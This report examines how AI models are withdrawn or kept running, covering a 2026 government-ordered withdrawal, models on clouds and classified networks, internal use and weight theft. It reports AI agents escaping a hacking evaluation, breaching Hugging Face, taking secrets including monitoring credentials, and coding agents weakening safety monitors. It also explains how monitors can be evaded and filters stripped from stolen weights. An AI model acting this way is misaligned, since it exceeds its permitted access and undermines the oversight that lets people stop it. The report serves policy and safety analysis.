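Switching the models back on took much longer than switching them off, for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday, with officials reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards. By Thursday, the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that would include a way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

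Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a letter dated June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), but he did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. The approval also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to the passage of the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

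The letter replaced the government's earlier rule with one that Anthropic could apply. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, even among an American company's staff, but it knew which organizations held its accounts. Once Lutnick supplied a list of organizations and exempted their foreign staff, Anthropic could restore their access and keep everyone else out. A spokesperson told Axios that the company was working to do this as quickly as possible (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). If the government had started with such a list on June 12, it might have restricted the models without taking them from the NSA.

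On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day, as did GitHub and Vercel on theirs. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a developer also found it working on Amazon's cloud on July 1. The public had been without Fable 5 for between eighteen and nineteen days.

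Mythos 5 remained more restricted. On June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic restored the same underlying model but added a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also stopped more requests that were harmless, especially in routine programming, which made the model somewhat less useful to some users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some were complaining of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

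Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic published more detailed commitments. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and have a team watching for new jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

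These measures should help Anthropic and the government notice problems sooner and argue less about how serious they are. Anthropic promised to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It did not promise to withdraw a model during an investigation, which officials had asked it to do on June 12, and it set no time limit for withdrawing one if the government ordered it to again.

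## Copies that run on machines the developer does not control

In June 2026 Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Amazon's customers reached the models through Amazon's service. Developers of closed models place copies with cloud companies, on customers' premises and inside classified government networks. In some of these places the developer can neither see what the model is doing nor stop it.

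### Cloud marketplaces

Many businesses already rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and prefer to get their AI models there too. Each of the three runs a marketplace: Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's model catalogue and Microsoft Foundry. The customer pays the cloud company and sends requests to its gateway.

According to Amazon's security documentation for Bedrock, Amazon copies each supplier's model into accounts that its own staff run. The supplier cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot read customers' prompts or the model's replies. If a criminal uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's automated checks have to catch the abuse, and Amazon has to close the account. Google also runs Claude as a managed service on its own cloud.

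Even within one catalogue, such as Microsoft Foundry, different companies can run the machines behind different models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and tells customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts. When Claude joined Foundry in November 2025, requests to it went to machines Anthropic operated, according to Anthropic's documentation. Customers would hardly have noticed the difference, but it meant that Anthropic could shut down Claude on Foundry, while Microsoft had that control over OpenAI's models.

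The contracts between developers and cloud companies are mostly secret. The major sellers removed Fable 5 in June, but a government order backed Anthropic's request, so it is unclear whether Amazon would have to remove a model on Anthropic's judgment alone. OpenAI may have less power to make Microsoft remove a model. In October 2025, the two companies announced an agreement that gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. They did not mention any right for OpenAI to recall one.

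Still, a cloud company is about the best outside host a developer could have in an emergency. It has engineers on duty at all hours and can change its gateways as quickly as the developer can. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing by Anthropic, lists Amazon and Google as the only public companies that own 10% or more of Anthropic's stock. So they would share the cost of a disaster, though they also earn money for as long as the model stays on sale. A developer that relies on them loses some time and most of its view of customers, but it can probably still get a model withdrawn.

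### Copies on a customer's own hardware

Some customers will not send their data to an outside company, so the developer installs the model on machines in the customer's building. Google has offered Gemini this way since August 2025, on Google Distributed Cloud. One edition is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to Google or the internet, and the customer or a contractor can operate it. Mistral, a French developer, made a similar offer in May 2025 with Mistral Medium 3. It did not publish the weights, but a business could run the model on as few as four of its own chips.

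Developers can encrypt the weights on such machines. Some chips decrypt a model only inside a protected area, so the customer can use it but cannot easily copy it. This makes theft harder, but it does not let the developer stop the model remotely.

A developer could build in a way to shut down these copies. Software on a connected machine could check daily for the developer's authorisation and stop if it received none. On an air-gapped machine, it could stop on a fixed date unless someone brought in a new licence file. If licences lasted 90 days and a dangerous fault came to light at a random moment, the copy would run for another 45 days on average. The customer would also have to accept the risk that its system would stop if a new licence arrived late.

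Without such a mechanism, the developer can rely only on its contract with the customer. It can end the licence and stop supplying updates, and most customers would then turn the model off. A customer that refused could keep running the version it had, much as it could with an open-weight model.

The table compares these arrangements with a developer's own service. Its last row describes Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

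| Where the model runs | Who holds a copy of the weights | Who can stop it | What the developer sees | What the contract gives the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | Requests and replies, within its privacy terms | A right to suspend customers |
| Cloud company's service, such as Bedrock | The developer and the cloud company | The cloud company | Little or nothing of what customers write | Usage rules that customers must accept; any right of recall is secret |
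| Customer's air-gapped machines | The developer and, usually encrypted, the customer | Whoever operates the machines | Only what the customer reports | A right to end the licence and updates |
| Classified US network | The developer and the government's contractor | The contractor or the government | Nothing directly | Usage limits that it cannot enforce by technical means |

### Claude on classified networks

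Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department. The work began in 2024, and in July 2025 the two sides signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* lists intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude.

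Anthropic trains versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, that are less likely than its commercial models to refuse to handle classified material. The government tests and approves each version before using it. The model then runs on the platform of a partner such as Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to the military.

In March 2026, Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy said in a sworn statement that the company loses all access to a copy of Claude once a contractor has installed it on an air-gapped government system, according to the news site AIChief. He said Anthropic has no remote kill switch or hidden back door and cannot send unauthorized updates. Ramasamy built the team that brings Claude to national-security customers and previously spent six years at Amazon's cloud division, where he oversaw AI systems for government clients.

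After the judges asked how Claude operates once the Department has it, Anthropic's lawyers wrote in their April 22 appeal brief that the company's staff "cannot log into a Department system to modify or disable a running model". Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude or run its own monitoring there. Its usage policy still applies as a contract, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

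Anthropic almost certainly cannot switch off these copies of Claude. Its description of the system fits how an air-gapped system works, since a developer cannot change the rules on a gateway it cannot reach. The government also seems to have produced no evidence of a back door, and it later won its case on a different ground. Anthropic did have an obvious interest in describing the system this way, because it was trying to prove that it could not sabotage the military.

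### How the Pentagon came to call Anthropic a risk

Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department had accepted these limits when it began using Claude. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on another military platform, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax its other restrictions but kept those two.

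The argument grew worse after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. If the official's account is right, Anthropic had to ask a contractor whether its own model had been used.

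On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to take over Claude for the Department's use. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which he signed on March 3. Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

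Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the government's reasons in a memo. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" over the military, and that the company might disable Claude or secretly alter it during a war. He cited Anthropic's control over the model's training and safeguards, and he took the Maduro episode as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. In a later declaration, he argued that Anthropic could affect Claude both before and after delivery, and pointed to the company's security-cleared engineers. Anthropic answered that those engineers could access a military copy only with the Department's permission and under its supervision.

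Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On September 25 it ruled for the government by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority.

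### What the appeals court accepted

Anthropic denied having a kill switch. The majority did not find that it had one, but pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Katsas had raised the same point at the hearing in May, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

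Anthropic and the judges were largely talking about different powers. Anthropic cannot stop a copy that the military already has, but it can decide what the next version will refuse to do and whether to supply one at all. Control over future versions matters a great deal to a customer planning years ahead. It is of little use in an emergency, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in the current version can train a better one but still needs the customer to install it.

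The ruling gives developers a reason not to keep a remote shutdown switch. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, a vendor that kept a switch purely for safety could look like a greater supply-chain risk than Anthropic, which had none.

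Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law applied only to deliberate subversion and deception, not to a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, but the designation stands for now. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He noted that since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

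### Six months to remove one model

Before the designation, the official who spoke to Axios conceded that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, because rival models were "just behind" for specialized government work. *Security Management* reported that removal would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into their models and rethink how they shared it with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. They would then have to check that the replacements worked as the military expected.

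On March 6 the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2. Anthropic argued in court that nobody who truly feared sabotage would keep the software in military systems for half a year. That is a fair criticism of Michael's language, but the delay makes sense if Anthropic was right about the technology, because a copy that its developer cannot access is fairly safe to keep while engineers prepare a replacement.

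It is unclear how the removal went. The Department cancelled the $200 million agreement, and OpenAI then made a deal to supply the military, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. But parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Department, were using Mythos 5 when Anthropic withdrew it in June, three months after the removal order. So the agency had adopted a new Anthropic model while it was supposed to be removing the old ones.

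In October, after the deadline, lawyers were still advising military contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). This is only weak evidence that removal was late, because the lawyers may have been recommending more than the designation required. The designation covers Claude only where companies use it directly in their military contracts (Amodei, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, March 2026). There seems to be no public account of whether the Department met its deadline or when it shut down its last copy.

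In an emergency, the military could stop Claude much faster, because the contractor running a copy could unload it in minutes. Most of the months-long delay comes from keeping the work going without Claude. But commanders who know they will lose their planning or intelligence tools for months have a strong reason to doubt a warning about the model, or to wait for more evidence before acting on it.

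### A switch the customer does not want

The administration has turned the military's worry into policy. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, quotes a national-security memo under which no company should be able to "disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. The memo also bars companies from materially changing such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Krikorian found it ironic that in June the same administration caused this kind of sudden shutdown for civilian users, whom the memo does not protect.

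The military has good reasons for the rule. A company might withdraw a model during a war over a contract dispute, and an enemy that broke into the company might use its remote switch to do the same. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

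But the same rule removes a safeguard that developers cite when they argue for closed models. If Anthropic discovered that a version of Claude could be made to leak secrets or had begun to deceive its users, it could block that version on its own service within minutes. It would have to warn the Department and persuade it to act on the copies running on classified networks. Anthropic has not asked for more control than that. It told the court it wanted no approval role in military decisions, and it had offered contract language giving up any operational veto.

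The contractor and the Department can still stop those copies, and they are better placed than Anthropic to do so for some dangers, because they can see when an officer misuses Claude or the model makes strange mistakes in an operation, and Anthropic cannot. If Anthropic's researchers find a hidden flaw in the weights, they will know about it first but cannot shut down the copies themselves. A contract could require the developer to report serious flaws at once, and require the host to suspend the model or justify in writing why it will not. The memo, as Krikorian quotes it, would seem to allow this, since the government would still make the decision.

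Such a contract would work only if the host took the warning seriously. In the spring of 2026 the Department was calling Anthropic a "hostile party" while still running its model. If the company had warned that Claude had become dangerous, the Department might have seen the warning as the interference it feared.

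## Models in use inside the company that built them

A developer controls every copy of a model that it runs for its own staff, so these copies should be the easiest to stop, but outsiders know the least about them. A company that withdraws a model from the public may keep using it to write code, do research, test safeguards and train the model's successors, and some models are never released. In July 2026, agents running mainly on an unreleased model broke into another company's systems. OpenAI, which had built the model, took nine days to realize that it was responsible.

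### Why internal use can outlast a withdrawal

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that companies have strong reasons to use their best models internally. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a company that automates part of their work can build better models, which then automate more of it. The paper predicted that companies might sell less access to their strongest models to keep this advantage.

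These reasons still apply after a company withdraws a model from the public. A withdrawal may strengthen them, since the chips that served customers become available for research. Internal use also often starts before release, although Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The version that staff use may also be more dangerous than the one the public can no longer use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and use other AI systems, which a public chatbot can't do on the company's servers.

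Developers sometimes have to remove safeguards to measure the most harm a model could do, because filters would block some of it. But a model can behave very differently without them. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked the systems around them during a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents had the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

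When a public model misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it. Internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper note, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. In June, any customer could check whether Fable 5 still answered, as Willison did with his script, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether its engineers were still using the model.

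### How much of the work AI does at OpenAI

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its internal use of AI. Its report *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) states that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. These figures measure how long agents run, and an hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

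AI use inside OpenAI is growing quickly. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. By October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 18, 2026). This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

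The agents are also succeeding more often. In October they completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the models may not have improved by quite that much. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to pause or release a model.

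OpenAI could therefore stop its agents and carry on with human researchers, but it would lose more by doing so as time goes on. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Researchers also have less human help that they might fall back on. Some teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues with technical problems. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding office hours.

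Agents also help detect problems. OpenAI published separate success rates for some tasks, including 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. A company that suspects a model of misbehaving may therefore have to switch off part of its monitoring or rely on monitoring by the model it suspects. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

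### Three warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym, with some safeguards turned off. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and agents that were stuck went looking for answers in the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the damage was done by a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release and that only a few employees used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part.

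The dates and times below come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Times are in UTC, and some events have only a date.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and notices forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym, and the run continues |
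| July 4, late | A software service that the agents have been misusing fails |
| July 5, 19:50 | Staff restoring the service find unusual activity and open a security incident |
| July 6, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt version of the service online |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server |
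| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 13 | Last day of the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual activity on the company's own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the intrusion |

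OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the intrusion began. On June 27, the monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff correctly identified the evaluation responsible but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has not explained why, but a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alarm during one is easy to dismiss. Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI later started others, but it would have given someone a reason to ask what the agents were doing.

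OpenAI responded more strongly on July 5. It took the failed service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weakness that responders had found. But it resumed the evaluations two days later, and within about a day agents were back on the internet. Nobody with the authority to keep the evaluations off had all the relevant information. The leaders handling the incident did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, or why it mattered, although one team had seen this in May and so had the responders on June 27.

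Weekend staffing may have made oversight harder. June 27 was a Saturday, July 5 was the Sunday of a holiday weekend, and July 19 was also a Sunday. Agents work through weekends, when a company is likely to have fewer senior people available to judge an ambiguous alert.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it on its own systems. It worked out that an AI agent was responsible and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So for several days OpenAI, which could have switched off the model, did not know about the attack, and Hugging Face could not switch the model off itself. On July 17 OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

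Hugging Face could defend itself by cutting off the intruder's access, even without knowing whose model it was. A victim with weaker security might have needed OpenAI to stop the model, but would not have known to call the company.

### How OpenAI stopped the prototype

The monitoring tool's second alert led responders to stop the runs. They began five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, a day before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. In June, Anthropic took almost an hour less to withdraw Fable 5 from the public after the government's letter arrived. In both cases, people probably spent most of the time working out what was happening and what to do about it.

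The delay mattered because at 14:43, while responders were still investigating, agents inside OpenAI's network used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool, but an intruder with that access might have been able to make the next alarm less likely.

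Stopping every use of the prototype took longer than stopping the test. On July 20 OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and temporarily shut down a service used for training. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down every job that used the prototype's family of models, and had locked up the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and serving of the prototype and of models derived from it. On July 28 OpenAI (2026) updated its statement to say that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access.

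The next day, OpenAI shut down another version from the same family, a saved checkpoint that was receiving little traffic and that the earlier search had missed. Nine days after the company had traced the intrusion to its own agents, it was still finding copies on its machines. Research models are probably harder to track than public ones, because training produces many versions and staff may use them for small experiments.

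OpenAI moved the family's weights to restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations. It has not said that it deleted them. OpenAI also arranged for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the models' behaviour.

Some AI models have tried to avoid shutdown in laboratory tests, but OpenAI does not report any such resistance when its responders acted. Once the responders had identified the model and decided to stop it, they could do so with ordinary engineering.

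The shutdown disrupted OpenAI's training plans. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI accepted these delays after a public and embarrassing failure, so its decision is weak evidence of whether it would accept them in response to a warning alone.

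### Other models took up the work

Stopping one model inside a company does not necessarily slow the company's research. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra, the model it was preparing to release, to more secure environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

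These percentages imply that the other models were already using almost three times as much computing power as Astra. If Astra had been using 100 chips and the others 293, a week later Astra would have been using 41 and the others 343, and the total would have fallen by about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that compute will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive. Its data cover only one company and one week, but the explanation is plausible because no company wants to leave expensive chips idle. Moving the chips to weaker models solves most of the problem if the worry is Astra's hacking ability, but restricting one model may hardly help if the worry is that AI research is moving faster than anyone can make it safe. At about the time the September report came out, OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules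 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### New rules for stopping a run

On June 27 the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed how its staff should respond to alerts. The most severe alerts now page security and research staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

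The rule would probably have helped on July 19. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour. The pause would then have come shortly after 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets. It is less clear whether the rule would have worked on June 27, because someone would first have had to classify that alert as severe.

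OpenAI also requires more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It had already used programs to flag signs of misbehaviour in this reasoning, but was not running them on the evaluations in the incident. It now runs them on all reinforcement learning training and on all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, it also runs them during everyday use with tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

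That claim is believable, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. However, OpenAI improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the monitors may be worse at catching other kinds of misbehaviour. They would also be less useful against a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

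OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which might have prevented the hasty restart on July 7. It is building software that can halt every evaluation of a given type, or every run of a given agent, across the company. It also plans to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. Automatic shutdowns will sometimes stop harmless work, but stopping an internal experiment wastes some computing time without cutting off any customers.

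OpenAI made these commitments to itself. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether its staff follow the 30-minute rule or how often they decide that an alert is false.

### What the law covers

Laws on AI often apply when a company "deploys" a model or puts it on the market, which raises the question of whether internal use counts. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some explicitly included internal use.

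Kwon and Casper looked more closely at four frameworks as they stood in January 2026. The table summarizes their findings.

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | What it requires | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Yes, explicitly | Confidential summaries of the risks every quarter; incident reports within 15 days; protection for certain whistleblowers | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition; no independent body checks the summaries |
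| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Yes, explicitly, but only in New York | Registration of developers; quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | The same undefined terms; no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | A safety and security framework; reports of serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | Detailed reports on a model are due only when it goes on the market; the developer decides which changes call for a new assessment |
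| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from September 2025 | Not in practice, because enforcement applies only to released systems | Code, data and weights at the government's request | Officials must already know which company to ask |

SB 53 and EU law might not have covered the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face incident. SB 53 covers internal use, but a prototype that only a few employees run might not count as "extensively" used. The EU exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI could have argued that the prototype qualified for this exemption, though a regulator might have answered that research at a company selling AI has a commercial purpose. Either law could cover the coding agents that thousands of employees use every day and miss a more dangerous experimental model.

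Reporting deadlines would also have been of limited use. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as a reportable incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, after the intrusion had begun. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, early enough for an official to ask questions. But OpenAI did not think it had a serious incident on June 27, so it would not have reported one. Whistleblower protection could help more in such a case, because an employee who disagreed with the decision to continue could tell the state.

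Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face intrusion on July 23 when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which was already in draft before the intrusion became public. The bill's reporting requirement would exclude events during "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it might not have applied to this case. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says agents escaped their testing environments, EconoTimes reports. He is asking for a court order that would require safeguards. OpenAI had said in July that its review found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

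All these measures depend heavily on what the company notices and reports. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. In 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended a less intrusive approach, in which each company would have a dedicated team to supervise internal deployment and a board to oversee decisions about it. They also wanted companies to give selected government agencies information about a model before using it internally.

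An inspector or a dedicated team would have had a fair chance of connecting what different people at OpenAI saw in May, June and early July. As an outsider, an inspector would also have had less reason to worry about delaying the company's research. But an inspector who saw the June 27 alert would still have needed enough expertise to disagree with the engineers who thought the run could continue.

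## What weight theft does to the off switch

OpenAI could shut down the overlooked version of its prototype on July 29 because it was on OpenAI's own machines. If a thief had held that version, OpenAI could not have found it by searching its own systems, or stopped it after locating it. Blocking a model's name, unloading its copies and cutting the power all require control of the machines or help from whoever controls them. A single theft can leave a developer unable to shut a model down everywhere, because the thief can copy the file as often as they like.

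After a theft, a shutdown may also hurt legitimate users without stopping the thieves. Suppose a foreign spy agency had copied Mythos 5 before Anthropic withdrew it in June. The withdrawal would have taken the model from companies that were using it to fix flaws in their software, while the spies kept their copy. A developer that learns of a theft may therefore do better to keep serving the model, at least to defenders.

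### What a thief still needs

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, the standard study of this problem. It found that to run the model, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it and a thief might work it out from the weights file. In 2024, RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

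The thief also needs software to load the weights and handle requests, and people who can make it work. Free programs such as vLLM can run published models. A closed model may have unusual features or be set up for chips the thief lacks, but a few skilled engineers could probably adapt the software. Hardware for a single copy is a small obstacle, as Hyperstack showed by running Kimi K3 for $64 an hour in a test. A hacking group would not need the data center required to serve millions of people.

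The filters that developers put around their models are mostly separate programs, so a thief who steals the weights can run the model without those filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model. A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is part of its weights, but anyone who has the weights can usually train it away.

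However, the thief gets no later versions, so a stolen model falls behind as developers release better ones. It is therefore most dangerous in the months before anyone else outside the company has a similar model.

### Spies, criminals and public leaks

A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, because it would have the chips and engineers to run the model itself and its advantage would last only as long as others lacked it. The developer might never find out about the theft. Withdrawing the model would still cut off ordinary criminals, but not the state. The developer's government could try to stop the state through diplomacy, sanctions or an attack on the machines running the model. The state's copy could also be leaked or stolen. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

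Criminals might use a stolen model themselves or sell copies. Police can seize servers, and cloud companies can shut down stolen models they find on rented machines. But shutting a model down completely would require finding every copy, and each sale adds another. Sellers have a reason to limit the number of buyers, because a widely available file is harder to sell, but they cannot stop a buyer from passing it on.

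A public leak effectively makes a closed model open-weight. Lawful businesses would probably avoid the model because they would have no licence, and large websites would remove the files if the developer asked. Neither would do much to stop people who wanted to use the model for crime.

Leaks of this kind have happened before. Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a Mistral model leaked, and the company's chief executive attributed the leak to an employee of an early customer. RAND cites both cases but counts only one as definitely a leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In both, the weights seem to have come from someone the developer had given access to, rather than from a hacker who broke into its systems. Developers who install models on customers' machines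 run the same risk.

Both leaks are good evidence that a leak is permanent. Neither is known to have caused a disaster, but the leaked models were weak by 2026 standards, so we can infer little from them about the harm the next leak would do.

### Which attackers developers can stop

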